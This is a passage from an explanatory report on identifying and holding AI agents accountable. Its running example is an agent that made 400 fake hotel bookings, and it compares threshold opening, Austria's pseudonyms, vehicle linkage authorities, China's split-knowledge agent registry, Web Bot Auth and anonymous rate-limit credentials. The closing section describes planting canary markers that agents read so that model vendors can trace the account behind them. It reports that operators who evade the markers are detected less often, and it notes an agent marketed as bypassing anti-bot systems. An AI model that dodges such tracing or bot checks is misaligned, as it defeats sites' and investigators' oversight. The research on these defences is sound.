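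The third option, threshold opening, requires any k out of n holders to cooperate. It splits the key x into shares. For two out of three, the system picks a random number a and gives the holders x + a, x + 2a and x + 3a. If x is 7 and a is 5, the shares are 12, 17 and 22. One share alone doesn't reveal x, since a could be anything. Two shares are enough to calculate it. For example, twice the first minus the second is 24 − 17 = 7. In practice, each cooperating holder applies its own share to the sealed value, and the partial results combine to unseal that value alone, without the holders ever reassembling the key.

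To compare these options, suppose each holder is corrupt with probability 0.1 and unavailable with probability 0.1, independently of the others. These figures are illustrative, not estimates. A wrongful opening requires at least k corrupt holders, and a rightful opening fails when fewer than k holders are available.

| Arrangement | Wrongful opening possible | Rightful opening fails |
|---|---|---|
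| One holder | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Two out of two | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19 |
| Two out of three | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| Three out of five | 0.009 | 0.009 |

The figure for two out of three is the chance that exactly two holders are corrupt, which can happen in three ways (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027), plus the 0.001 chance that all three are. In general, if each holder is corrupt with probability p, the risk is the sum of C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ for j from k to n, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j holders out of n.

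Requiring two out of two holders protects users best among the arrangements with up to three holders, but it nearly doubles the hotel's chance of getting nothing. Requiring two out of three protects users better than a single holder does and makes the hotel less likely to get nothing, but it costs more to run and protects users somewhat less than two out of two.

These figures assume that the holders fail independently, which they often won't. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a single event makes all three holders cooperate in a wrongful opening, such as an improper order from a court with power over each of them or an instruction from a company that owns them all. If two of the three holders are needed to open a link, the risk of a wrongful opening rises from 0.028 to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.028, or about 0.077. Adding holders under the same court or owner cannot bring it below 0.05. If one owner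 commands every holder and is corrupt with probability 0.1, the risk is 0.1 however many holders there are. He et al. accept this limit for the Chinese scheme, whose two holders answer to one state. An outage can also affect every holder at once, for instance if they all rent servers from the same cloud provider.

If the holders were in different countries, it would be harder for one court to compel them all. The hotel might then need two courts to agree before it could get an opening. That may amount to a refusal when the hotel is only trying to recover the price of some rooms, because the claim may be too small to justify going to both courts.

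### Austria's sector-specific identifiers

Austria has used service-specific pseudonyms since 2004. The state enrols everyone at birth or when they first register as a resident, and nobody can opt out. A central authority then computes a sector-specific personal identifier, or bPk, for each area of government. Krenn and colleagues give the formula as

bPk = Hash(Enc(sk, uid), SP)

Here uid is the person's number in the residents' register, sk is the authority's secret key, Enc is encryption, SP is the public name of the service or sector, and Hash is a one-way function. The tax office and a health service hold different numbers for the same person and can't match them on their own. The authority can translate one number into another when two public bodies must work on the same case, and it can identify the person if someone abuses a pseudonym. Private companies have been able to use bPks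 since 2018, and the authority now handles more than 2.5 billion queries a year.

This is good evidence that pseudonyms with a linking party can work for a whole country. But the system has a single holder, and Krenn and colleagues list the consequences. The authority takes part whenever someone logs in with a bPk, so it learns who uses which service, when and how often. An intruder with access to that data could build profiles of millions of people. If the authority's systems go down, nobody can obtain a bPk. Agents would make this worse, because one evening's search for a hotel room could mean dozens of logins, each visible to the authority.

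Austria tried to let users derive their own bPks by storing the encrypted number on an earlier citizen card. But a company couldn't tell a bPk from a random string, so a user could appear under a new number each time. The proofs in the 2026 proposal are meant to fix this by letting services check pseudonyms that users compute themselves. The authority would step in mainly to translate pseudonyms or identify users, and it would keep its power to open any pseudonym.

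Neither the current system nor the main design of the new one can revoke a user or replace a key, although Krenn and colleagues outline how to add this. The omission makes some sense for an identifier that the law imposes for life, but it would be a serious gap for agents, whose keys are stored on laptops and servers where thieves can copy them.

### Vehicle certificates with two linkage authorities

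A certificate system for American cars has the opposite strengths, because it can shut out an offender without identifying anyone. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault et al., 2018) describes a system for cars that broadcast their position and speed up to ten times a second, so that nearby cars can warn their drivers of a collision. The messages must be signed, or a prankster could set off false warnings. But if a car always signed with the same certificate, anyone with a few roadside receivers could track it. Each car therefore gets at least 20 certificates a week and switches between them, for example every five minutes.

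Blocking a faulty car then means cancelling all its certificates, including up to three years' worth that it may already have stored. To make this possible, two organisations called linkage authorities each start a chain of secret numbers, or seeds, for every car:

s(i) = Hash(id, s(i − 1))

where s(i) is the seed for week i and id identifies the linkage authority. From its seed for the week, each authority derives one half-value for each certificate. A separate certificate authority combines the two halves into a linkage value and puts that in the certificate:

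lv = plv₁ ⊕ plv₂

The operation ⊕ on two strings of bits gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they match, so 1011 ⊕ 0110 = 1101. A linkage authority that knows only its own half, 1011, cannot tell which certificate that half belongs to, because the other half could be any four bits.

To block a car from week i onwards, both linkage authorities release their seeds for that week. Every other car can then calculate the blocked car's linkage values from that week on and ignore messages that contain them. Since nobody can run the hash backwards, the car's trips in earlier weeks stay unlinked. An agent scheme could withdraw the credential behind 7731 in the same way, without exposing where else the agent had been booking.

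The knowledge that would allow tracking is spread over several organisations:

| Organisation | What it knows | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Registration authority | Which car asked for certificates | The contents of the certificates, which it delivers encrypted |
| Certificate authority | The contents and linkage value of each certificate | Which car receives it |
| Each linkage authority | Its own seeds and half-values | The other authority's half |
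| Misbehaviour authority | The messages that drivers' cars have reported | Any link between them, unless the others help |

If the misbehaviour authority suspects that two reported certificates belong to the same car, it gets the encrypted half-values from the certificate authority and asks one linkage authority, which can answer yes or no. If the answer justifies blocking, the registration authority refuses the car any new certificates, but does not tell the misbehaviour authority which car it is. No step reveals the driver's name. With a similar scheme, the hotel could have the agent stopped everywhere and find out whether 7731 and a troublesome number at another hotel belong to the same user, but it would not learn whom to bill.

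Brecht and colleagues strongly recommend that the certificate and linkage authorities demand a signed authorisation for every request, limit how many they answer, and keep logs for regular audits. They also insist that separate organisations run these authorities. A company that ran both linkage authorities could combine the halves and work out which certificates belong to the same car, and one that ran the certificate authority and either linkage authority could do much the same.

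Maintaining that separation is harder than designing it. According to USDOT's *V2X Security factsheet*, several commercial providers now issue certificates for real deployments. But 5GAA, an industry association for connected vehicles, found no common certificate policy in the United States or Canada in *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments* (2025). A few providers had written their own policies, which 5GAA judged incomplete. Without a common policy, a driver has to rely on each provider to keep its two linkage authorities separate.

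## China's national agent identity system

China has built a national identity system for AI agents that divides the record linking agents to people between two government bodies, whereas American cars depend on private providers to keep two linkage authorities apart. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the country's police, knows only the person, and the State Information Center (SIC), a public institution under China's economic planning agency, knows only the agent. Only these two bodies hold the reference number that joins their records. He et al., who documented the system in July 2026, call this arrangement "split-knowledge binding".

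Their paper is the main public account of the system, and its authors are insiders. Yifan He founded and runs Red Date Technology, which helped develop the platform and owns shares in the joint venture that operates it. The other three work for SIC, for the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which manages .cn web addresses, and for a state service that holds company registration data. They disclose all this and ask readers to take it into account. Outsiders have few other sources of information because the software is closed and nobody else can reproduce the system.

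### Who holds which half

The ministry's half comes from its identity service for people. Under rules in force since July 2025, websites can use this service to check whether a visitor is a real, verified person. In anonymous mode, the website receives confirmation and a reference number, but no name. Each organisation gets its own consistent number for the same person, as each branch of Austria's government does. SIC therefore can't use its number to track the person elsewhere.

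Real-name rules in China are much older. ARTICLE 19 (2025), a free-expression organisation, traces state-controlled online identity checks back to 2009, and notes that internet providers have since had to collect real names for services such as bulletin boards and online games. The idea of hiding names from businesses while the state keeps them is newer, and China applied it to people before agents. South China Morning Post's *Blockchain-managed IDs arrive in China with new government-backed scheme* describes RealDID, which was meant to let people log in to platforms without giving details such as a phone number. Red Date Technology's *Introduction of China RealDID System* (2024) calls the ministry's identity platform the only national infrastructure of its kind, so a designer who wants state-verified identities has no other supplier.

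| Who | What they store | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | Reference number and legal name | Anything about the agent |
| SIC | Reference number, an identifier for the person, each agent's public key and address | The name |
| CNNIC | Each agent's address, network location and public key | Any link to a person |
| A hotel | The agent's address and the proofs it has shown | The reference number and the name |

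### From a face scan to a name

Suppose a user in China runs agent 7731 at home and wants it to book hotels.

1. The user opens SIC's app, which redirects to the ministry's. The ministry checks the user's identity, with a face scan and a test that a live person is in front of the camera. It sends SIC the reference number and a confirmation that the person is real. SIC then issues the person a decentralised identifier without learning the name. This happens once per person.
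2. The user installs a connector, a program supplied by SIC, on the computer that runs the agent. The agent generates its own key pair and registers the public key with SIC. SIC signs a credential that ties this key to the person's identifier, and CNNIC issues the agent an address that looks like an email address. A second agent running separately needs its own key and credential, but the user doesn't repeat the face scan.
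3. When the agent makes a booking, it uses the credential to generate a fresh proof. The hotel's system can check that a verified person stands behind the agent. The proof contains neither the reference number nor the person's identifier.
4. The hotel's system stores the proof, in case of a dispute.
5. After the 400 cancellations, the hotel complains to the authorities. If they take up the case, a court or law-enforcement body orders SIC to hand over the reference number behind 7731.
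6. The same authority takes that number to the ministry and orders it to reveal whose it is. Only the authority ever holds both halves.

The hotel needs to keep less than it would in a scheme with sealed identities, because SIC has a register of agents and can find the reference number from the agent's address alone. The stored proofs are still needed to show that 7731 made the bookings.

According to He and colleagues, no Chinese law requires people to register their agents with the system, and services can accept agents without proof of registration. But a service that requires proof, such as a hotel, will turn unregistered agents away, so the pressure to register will grow as more services require it.

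### When a company runs the agent

The China Organization Data Service, rather than the police ministry, checks a company's identity. It belongs to the State Administration for Market Regulation and manages national registration data on companies and other organisations. He et al. describe the rest of the process only for individuals, partly because a company's identity is mostly on public record and so needs less protection.

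A public register can confirm that a travel company exists, but a hotel would also want to know whether that company runs agent 7731, which the register doesn't show. In the system as described, no business learns who is behind an agent, even when it is a company. The hotel might then have to go through the authorities to identify a company that would gladly have given its name. The company could solve this by also signing requests in its own name, and nothing seems to prevent that.

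A trace would also end at the travel company, because SIC records whoever links the agent, not the customers it serves. Identifying the customer who ordered the fake bookings would still depend on the company's own list. The design fits self-run agents better, since it assumes that agents run on their owner's computer, phone or cloud account, with no central platform hosting them.

### What the split protects

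The system protects users best from businesses. The hotel has nothing that leads directly to a name, so it can't leak or sell the name, and a court order against it would produce only agent addresses and proofs. Pope and Goodell's condition that users must trust the organisations that control their identity data still applies to the ministry and SIC, but no longer to every site the agent visits.

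A thief who breaks into one of the two bodies, or a dishonest employee at either, also learns little, because the ministry's records don't list agents and SIC's don't list names. An official who wants to trace someone improperly has to approach both bodies, whereas a single database would let any of these people match agents to names.

Anyone with copies of both sets of records could match them by their shared reference number and identify every registered agent's owner at once. Sealed values spread across the services would have limited the damage from a break-in.

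Services can track an agent even though they can't identify its owner. The agent's address is public and the same everywhere, so a hotel and an airline could pool their records on agent 7731. He and colleagues accept this, arguing that the combined profile describes an agent without naming a person. A user who wants to keep business trips separate from medical ones could run two agents with separate keys. Neither agent's proofs reveal the identifier they share, so the hotel couldn't connect them through the identity system.

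### What one state can do with both halves

Only the law keeps the halves separate. SIC and the ministry may disclose their records only in response to a valid legal order, but no software blocks disclosure under an improper one. He and colleagues acknowledge that Chinese authorities can lawfully compel both bodies to disclose. If the law came to allow it, no technical barrier would prevent the authorities from joining the records of every registered agent.

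The separation looks even weaker when the police want a user's name. Law-enforcement bodies are among those that may trace an agent, and the Ministry of Public Security is the national police authority. The requester and one of the two holders may therefore belong to the same ministry, leaving SIC as the only outside body that could object. He et al. stress that the two holders have different mandates and oversight, but do not discuss this overlap.

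They concede that threshold opening would resist abuse better. They didn't use it because the ministry's service already returned anonymous reference numbers, and a threshold scheme would have required rebuilding that national service. They add that the state would probably have appointed the key holders, so it could still have forced them all to cooperate.

No auditor can currently see a whole trace. SIC can log which agent's number it handed over, and the ministry can log which number it looked up, but anyone who combined the logs would hold both halves of the link. He et al. suggest that an oversight body is still needed, with the power to demand both logs under safeguards of its own. A more modest check would compare totals. If SIC handed over 40 numbers in a month and the ministry looked up 400 of the numbers it had issued to SIC, something would be wrong. This would catch lookups that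 bypassed SIC, but not an improper trace that went through both bodies.

The person traced gets no notice when the disclosure is part of a legal proceeding. He et al. argue that only the authority running the trace could give notice, because SIC handles a number and doesn't know that anyone has been identified. But SIC knows that it has surrendered the number behind 7731, and it has the agent's address, so it could in principle send a notice there without learning the user's name, perhaps after a delay to protect an investigation. The lack of notice seems to be more a policy choice than a consequence of the design.

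SIC can also see which agents belong to the same person, since they all share one reference number. If someone uses one agent for hotels and another for medical appointments, SIC can tell that the same unnamed person owns both. SIC starts with only a list of agents, but if someone adds the proofs that services have stored, the list becomes a record of behaviour, and one order to the ministry would reveal whose it is. A separate number for each agent would prevent this grouping but make it harder to trace or shut down all of one offender's agents. He and colleagues leave that choice open.

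The shared number also lets the state block all of a person's agents without naming the person. Only authorised government agencies may request a block, but SIC could technically impose one by itself. He et al. have not settled which agencies qualify, whether a block cancels existing credentials or only prevents new ones, or how a blocked person could appeal. These questions matter more as more services require the proof.

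Users also have to trust SIC's connector, because it is closed software running on their own machines. He and colleagues don't explain how a hotel's system checks whether a credential has been withdrawn. If the system queries SIC at every booking, SIC would find out which services each agent uses and when, as Austria's identity authority does with logins. SIC need not find this out if the system downloads a list of withdrawn credentials instead.

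He and colleagues acknowledge that the harshest reading of their system is "state legibility of the agent economy with privacy as its business-facing surface". They reply that registration is voluntary, that businesses really cannot see users' identities, and that neither body can identify anyone alone. But they accept that the design is defensible only where courts credibly constrain whoever does the tracing. Chinese users would most need to know whether China meets that condition, which He and colleagues decline to judge.

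### Whether the system has launched

In July 2026, He and colleagues described the system as built, working in internal tests and due for public launch in the third quarter. They reported no data from its use. They promised that later versions of the paper would aim to report the numbers of registered agents, owners and traces, and the misuse observed, if only as ranges, along with a candid account of at least one failure. Some figures may never be published because they are government data.

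They also committed to interpreting the results cautiously, which is sensible for people assessing their own product. If the authorities trace nobody in the first months, that might mean the system deters misuse or, equally, that hardly anyone has registered.

The third quarter ended on 30 September. By early December there appeared to be no public launch announcement, later version of the paper or usage figures. The system may be late, or it may have opened quietly. For now it is evidence that a state can build such a scheme for agents, but it provides little evidence about whether people will use it or whether the legal safeguards work.

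Two other Chinese systems, easily confused with this one, did open around that time. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, runs a network that registers agents and verifies their identities. According to *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026), carried by the state news agency Xinhua (新华网), the network's centre in Xiamen began a trial on 18 September, after one in Beijing. *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入*, from the newspaper Securities Times (证券时报), reports that the network was open to outside applicants by 9 October.

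The other is the AI Agent Trust Infrastructure, which CNNIC launched with Alibaba Cloud and others. IT168's *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台* (2026) describes it as issuing "digital passports" to agents. The platform ties each agent's identity to the internet's domain name system, backs it with certificates, and keeps registrations in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. CNNIC also issues the agent addresses in SIC's system, which makes the two easier to confuse, but the IT168 article does not mention SIC or a divided linking record. The fact that either system has opened does not show that SIC's has launched.

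### The identity codes under GB/Z 185-2026

China also has national standards for connecting agents, GB/Z 185-2026, which include an identity code for each agent. *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem* (Li, 2026) describes seven standards covering how agents identify themselves, find one another, work together and use outside tools. Their main purpose is to let agents from different makers cooperate. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reports that the framework also aims to cut costs and improve security so that more businesses adopt agents.

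The codes are already in use, at least on a small scale. *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026), a report from the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经), covers a ceremony in Beijing for the first batch. By 23 July, agents in key industries had received more than 2,000 codes, though these were not registrations in SIC's system.

| | SIC's system | GB/Z 185-2026 codes |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Tracing an agent to a verified owner whom services can't identify | Letting agents from different makers recognise and work with each other |
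| What a service learns about the owner | That a verified person or company exists | Not clear from published reports |
| Known use | No published figures | More than 2,000 codes by July 2026 |
| Obligation | Voluntary | Guidance for now, with plans to make the code standards mandatory |

It is unclear how much a code reveals about an agent's owner. 第一财经 calls each code a unique, traceable "digital ID card" and lists the difficulty of tracing agents among the problems the standards address. The report doesn't explain who can trace an agent, or whether a hotel that looked up a code would see the owner's name. A code could point to a public entry, as a company's registration number does, or to a record that only the authorities can open. The 2,000 codes are not evidence for either arrangement.

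This probably matters little for the first batch. If the agents work in key industries, most of their owners are presumably companies, which lose little by being named. It would matter more if the codes became compulsory for agents that people run at home. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports that the standards regulator plans to make the identity-code standards mandatory after pilot tests, but does not specify whether that would include private users. If it did, an agent might carry both a code and a credential from SIC. A hotel could then read the owner's name from the code's public entry, if there is one, and the division between SIC and the ministry would no longer hide the user from the hotel.

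## Signed companies, anonymous credentials and tracing through model vendors' logs

China's system and the two-layer scheme both need an organisation to keep a record linking agents to people. A hotel could try to manage without such a record by accepting only agents whose company signs for them, or by accepting any agent that proves it is under a booking limit. It could also wait until something goes wrong, then ask AI companies to search their logs for the account behind the bookings.

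### Requests signed by a company

Under Web Bot Auth, a company vouches for its agents through a web address it controls. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the version that an IETF working group is developing. If the travel company owns the domain travel.example, signing works like this:

1. The company publishes its public keys at a fixed address on travel.example.
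2. Its agent signs each request to the hotel. The request carries the signature, the address of the keys, a label showing which key to use, and the times at which the signature starts and stops being valid.
3. The hotel's software fetches the keys from travel.example and checks the signature. It can store the keys for later requests.

A successful check ties the request to travel.example. The hotel doesn't need to have dealt with the company before, and it can log, cap or block requests from travel.example much as it would those from an IP address. If the company replaces a stolen key, the hotel will still recognise it, because the hotel identifies the company by the address travel.example rather than by the key.

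The hotel's software must also check that the key came from the address the agent named. If it accepted any key it already knew, a rogue operator could sign with its own key, name travel.example as the source, and frame the travel company for the bookings.

Even a genuine signature can be weak evidence of what the agent did. The minimum signature covers the hotel's domain and the address of the keys, but not the page requested or the contents of the booking form, so until it expires it is valid for anything sent to that hotel. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours. Within that time, anyone who obtained one signed search could reuse the signature to make a reservation, and the travel company could truthfully deny having made it. A hotel that may need to prove what an agent did should require signatures that also cover the page and the form. The standard allows this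 but doesn't require it, because most automated traffic only fetches pages, and covering form contents would force every agent to delay sending data it could otherwise send immediately.

Meunier and Major state that a signature doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator can freely abandon one address and set up another. The protocol is for honest operators who want sites to recognise their agents, and it does not authenticate users.

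Support for Web Bot Auth has spread since the end of 2025, mostly among large companies. At that time, ChatGPT Agent was the only agent that Staufer and colleagues found signing its requests. According to CHEQ, which sells bot detection, Shopify announced in May 2026 that it signs bots and agents so that they qualify for higher rate limits, and Google started signing for its crawlers in June. Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* lists Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a platform for running agents, as signing by default, and Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai as checking signatures. Lumar still calls the protocol niche on the open web.

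A hotel that turned away every unsigned agent would lose many legitimate ones. Google is signing its traffic only gradually and, according to the marketing agency TechWyse, advises sites to keep checking IP addresses and user-agent text. Some developers also have little reason to sign. Staufer and colleagues note that Browser Use markets its agent as able to bypass anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

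### Why blocking a company punishes its honest users

Suppose 10,000 people book through the travel company's agent, and one of them makes the 400 fake reservations. The hotel sees the same address, travel.example, on every request. If it blocks that address, it loses the business of the other 9,999. If it limits the company to 50 reservations a day, the offender can use them all up early in the day. Companies would also be treated unequally, since a hotel can do without bookings from a small travel company but probably not those from ChatGPT.

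Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) describes the same problem from the point of view of a company that blocks attacks. When Cloudflare detects a known attack pattern, its best response is often to block everything else from the same source. If that source is an AI platform, honest users, such as someone ordering a pizza, lose access too. Older ways of separating users, such as IP addresses and browser details, work less well for AI agents because a platform's agents share a small range of addresses and run identical software.

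Sites can at least judge the company as a whole. Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) notes that identity alone doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Cloudflare now keeps checking whether bots it has verified follow a site's robots.txt file, which lists the pages bots may visit, and slow down when a site replies that they have sent too many requests. These checks give the travel company a reason to control its customers, but they don't help the hotel find the customer who caused the trouble.

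In November 2026, Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) still reported that agents act for millions of people but that only the intermediary is visible to a website's server. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that sites can now use a "Hashed User ID" to act on a single account behind a shared agent. Since the hash of an account number never changes, the hotel could block one customer and keep serving the rest.

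This is a pseudonym, and the company that runs the agent holds the record linking it to the user. The pseudonym's effect on privacy depends on whether each site gets a different one. A year earlier, Cloudflare had argued that extending Web Bot Auth from platforms to their individual users would create an unacceptable privacy risk.

None of this helps people who run their own agents, because they have no company to sign for them.

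### Tokens that prove a limit and nothing else

Cloudflare's alternative lets a site limit each user without recognising any of them. It builds on Privacy Pass, a published standard for single-use tokens. The user's software picks a random number, called a nullifier, and disguises it. An issuer signs the disguised number without seeing the original. The software then removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original number. To make a request, the agent sends the number and signature, and the site checks that the signature is valid and that nobody has used the number before.

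Cloudflare makes the AI platform responsible for limiting each user to a fair share of tokens, and calls it the attester. The user logs in, and the platform lets them collect, say, 100 tokens an hour. The platform's reputation depends on enforcing that limit, because an issuer can stop trusting an attester that hands out too many. Neither the platform, the issuer nor the hotel can tell which user a particular token came from.

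In the most common version of single-use tokens, each token adds about half a kilobyte of traffic, and an agent can't safely use the same token at two sites because the sites could tell that they had the same visitor. Nobody can revoke tokens once a user has them. An anonymous credential solves the first two problems by letting the user's software derive many tokens, each tied to the site the agent is visiting, from one signed credential.

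Cloudflare tested two designs. An agent can use an Anonymous Rate-Limited Credential (ARC) a fixed number of times, including for simultaneous requests. An Anonymous Credit Token (ACT) contains a counter. After each use, the site returns a replacement with an adjusted count, and the agent has to wait for it before making its next request.

ARC and ACT are both fast enough for a hotel. Issuing an ARC credential good for 1,000 uses took a server 1.35 milliseconds, compared with 99 milliseconds for 1,000 single-use tokens of one older type. Checking a use took 0.74 milliseconds, so the hotel could check all 800 bookings and cancellations in about 0.6 seconds. ACT took about 1.8 milliseconds per use. The bigger obstacle is that both designs require the issuer and the site to share a secret key. A credential from Cloudflare would therefore work only on sites that use Cloudflare, although less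 efficient versions without this restriction are possible.

### Anonymous Bot Authentication, step by step

Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, turn these parts into a complete system for agents and other bots. Their draft of April 2026 came out early for discussion, and they warn that it has had no significant security analysis. If the user runs the agent at home, and the hotel allows 20 reservations a day, the steps are as follows:

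1. The user registers the agent with an attester, which applies a published policy. It might require a registered company, a web domain or a payment of $100. If the agent qualifies, the attester signs a statement, called an attestation.
2. On the agent's first visit to the hotel, its software sends a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a valid attestation. The hotel learns which attester approved the agent but not which attestation it is. The software can even hide the attester among several with equivalent policies.
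3. The proof includes a nullifier specific to this hotel and this period, which prevents the agent from using the same attestation twice.
4. If the nullifier is new, the hotel issues an ARC credential good for 20 uses. In this design the hotel is its own issuer.
5. The agent uses the credential once for each reservation. The hotel can't connect these uses with one another or with the first visit. If the agent goes over 20, its extra uses become linkable and the hotel can refuse them.

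The nullifier in the third step can be written as

n = F(k, s, w)

where k is a secret belonging to the attestation, s is the hotel's domain and w is the current time window, such as today's date. Without w, this would be the formula for the pseudonym 7731 in the two-layer scheme. Adding w gives the agent a new number every day. The hotel also sees that number only when it issues the credential, whereas 7731 comes with every booking. It can enforce the limit but can't build up a history.

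The agent sends the zero-knowledge proof only once per period because the proof takes far more computation than using an ARC credential. An attestation works at any number of sites, and the attester doesn't learn which ones.

Under this system, the agent would make 20 reservations and then stop. An operator who wanted 400 in one day would need 20 attestations, or $2,000 if the attester charged $100 each. If registration were free, the limit would achieve very little. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that a bot can collect several credentials where registration is cheap and standards are low.

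The limit also has to be the same for everyone an attester approves, because the hotel can't tell them apart. Twenty reservations a day is plenty for a household but far too few for a travel company with 10,000 customers. The company would need an attester with a policy for heavy users, or it could act as the attester for its own customers, as AI platforms do in Cloudflare's proposal.

### What the hotel gives up, and why

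Rescorla and Barnes list the uses their system doesn't support. A site can't keep lists of bots to block or admit, and it can't audit what a particular bot has done. In general, it loses every defence that depends on knowing who the abuser is. Some attacks, such as trying stolen passwords on many accounts, also become harder to spot.

The agent can therefore return to the hotel tomorrow and make another 20 reservations. The attester could refuse to renew the agent's attestation, but the hotel cannot tell the attester which agent to refuse. There is also no record to open if the hotel wants compensation. The hotel could have a rough blocklist if, for example, there were many attesters with narrow policies and it rejected some of them. But the fewer agents an attester approves, the easier it is to guess which one is visiting.

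Rescorla and Barnes chose these losses deliberately. They want sites to limit the harm bots do without making it trivial to discriminate against individual bots, and they argue that identifying every bot would damage the open web. A site that can recognise each visitor's software can admit the big companies' agents and shut out newcomers. In a related proposal of June 2026, Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, cites Web Environment Integrity, a plan Google abandoned in 2023 that would have let devices prove to websites which software they were running. Mozilla argues that if sites had used it to admit only approved software, building a new browser would have become virtually impossible.

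The argument is strongest for public web pages, because serving an unfamiliar visitor does a site little harm and the public would be much worse off if only a few companies' software could read the web. It is weaker for hotel bookings, because each reservation takes a room off sale. A hotel could still accept anonymous agents if they paid a deposit.

### Mozilla's PACT

Mozilla's own proposal, Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), would restore some of the hotel's power to respond to bad behaviour. It grew out of a workshop in May 2026 with Cloudflare, Google's Chrome team and others. Mozilla uses its own names for the parties:

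- An Anchor has evidence that a user is not one of a thousand fake accounts, such as a paid subscription or a verified phone number. It plays the part of the attester.
- An Endorsement is a single-use token that the Anchor gives the user.
- A Moderator manages limits for a site. It can be the site itself or a service that many sites share, but each site may choose only one.
- A Credential is what the Moderator gives the user in exchange for an Endorsement. It contains a balance, as ACT does.

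The browser proves that its Endorsement came from an Anchor the Moderator trusts, without revealing which one. If the browser named the Anchor, the hotel might learn that the user has an account with a particular clinic or dating site. The Moderator can then raise or lower the Credential's balance each time the user visits, without ever seeing it. It can also cut the user off by refusing to return an updated Credential.

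A hotel could use the credit balance as a non-monetary deposit. Suppose each new Credential has 100 credits, and a reservation takes five, which the hotel returns after a completed stay. This hardly affects a family that books one room. The agent in the hotel example runs out of credits after 20 reservations and doesn't automatically get 20 more reservations the next day, as it would under Anonymous Bot Authentication. If several hotels share a Moderator, credits the agent uses at one hotel also reduce its balance at the others.

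An agent can take part by carrying its user's Credentials, in which case the user loses access if the agent misbehaves. Or the company that runs the agent can act as an Anchor and vouch for it. Under the broad definition that Feigenbaum and colleagues favour, losing access counts as accountability, even though it doesn't compensate the hotel for its empty rooms.

PACT shares a weakness with Cloudflare's designs in that the site has to react while the agent is presenting its credential. Cloudflare points out that attacks may become visible only across many requests. If the hotel discovers a week later that a guest's booking was fraudulent, it can't find the credential used to make it.

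Hiding the Anchor also prevents the Moderator from knowing whether a user has a long-standing bank account or a free email address, so it must give everyone the same starting balance. Mozilla expects this balance to match what the weakest Anchor justifies. It proposes measuring each Anchor's quality by adding up encrypted reports, so a site learns that one Anchor's users cause more trouble without learning who they are. Mozilla says many details remain open and the whole system needs rigorous privacy and security analysis.

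### Finding the account in a model vendor's logs

Signatures and anonymous credentials work only if the agent presents them. Chocron and colleagues propose a method for agents that present neither. Many capable agents rely on a model that runs on the servers of a hosting company, here called the vendor. Wherever the agent's own software runs, it sends what it reads to the vendor, which logs it under a customer's account. A distinctive marker on a page can therefore appear in that log.

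The marker has to travel into the agent because only the vendor knows about accounts. A watermark in the agent's output could show which model wrote a message but not which of the vendor's customers was using it. The search has five steps:

1. An authorised body, acting for the hotel, puts a marker (Chocron and colleagues call it a canary) into something the agent will read.
2. It records when the agent read it.
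3. It sends the marker and a narrow time window to each vendor that takes part.
4. Each vendor searches the sessions that were active in that window and ranks those that match. The search happens inside the company, so outsiders don't see unrelated customers' sessions.
5. The vendor can warn, slow down or suspend the account. It can also give the result to investigators, who may use legal process to get the customer's details.

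The simplest marker is an exact string, such as a random code. Any string that is unique within the period searched will work, so the hotel may not need to add one in advance. Its confirmation pages presumably showed a different booking reference for each of the 400 reservations, and the agent probably sent those pages to its model.

Exact strings can get lost, for example when a phone agent mishears a code or a browsing agent summarises a page. The body can instead plant k traits, such as a caller's mood and way of speaking, or a page's purpose and style. The vendor reports a match if it finds at least m of them. Few sessions will share a particular combination within a few minutes, even though many will share any one trait.

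### How well the search worked

Chocron and colleagues tested this in three settings. For chat, a small Qwen model wrote 200,000 conversations of 12 turns each, covering 41 everyday scenarios. For web browsing, they marked pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. For hacking, they built an agent on another small Qwen model and had it attempt 15 practice challenges, each of which involved breaking into a website to find a hidden code. The table gives results for planted traits. The web figures come from an earlier version of the paper.

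| Setting | Traits planted and needed | Unmarked material | Found, ordinary operators | False matches | Found, evasive operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 9 planted, 2 needed | 180,000 conversations | Nearly all | 0.5% for each single trait | 92% in the harder of two tests |
| Web pages | 5 planted, 3 needed | About 7,000 pages | Nearly all | None | 82% |
| Hacking | 7 planted, 5 needed | 150 sessions | 100% | 3.8% | 97% and 84% in two tests |

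Searching for exact strings worked even better with ordinary operators. In the earlier version's chat tests, it found almost all of them with almost no false matches, but it found about 20% of evasive operators. The method suits a case like the hotel's if the cause was a careless limit or a model's mistake, because then nobody is trying to hide.

Even low false-match rates for traits can implicate innocent accounts when the log is large. In the chat setting, if the nine traits occurred independently, about 0.09% of unrelated conversations would contain at least two by chance. A search of 13,000 sessions would then return about 11 innocent accounts along with the right one. Requiring four traits would remove nearly all of these, but the search would find only 47% of evasive operators' sessions in the harder test.

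At the 3.8% rate from the hacking tests, a search of 13,000 sessions would return about 490 innocent accounts. The real number would probably be lower, because the unmarked sessions in those tests involved the same practice websites as the marked ones, and most sessions in a real log would look quite different. But the hacking results may also overstate how well the method works, since Chocron and colleagues chose the detection threshold after seeing how each option performed. They describe the output as a ranked list for a vendor's staff to review, and it should not be treated as proof against anyone on it.

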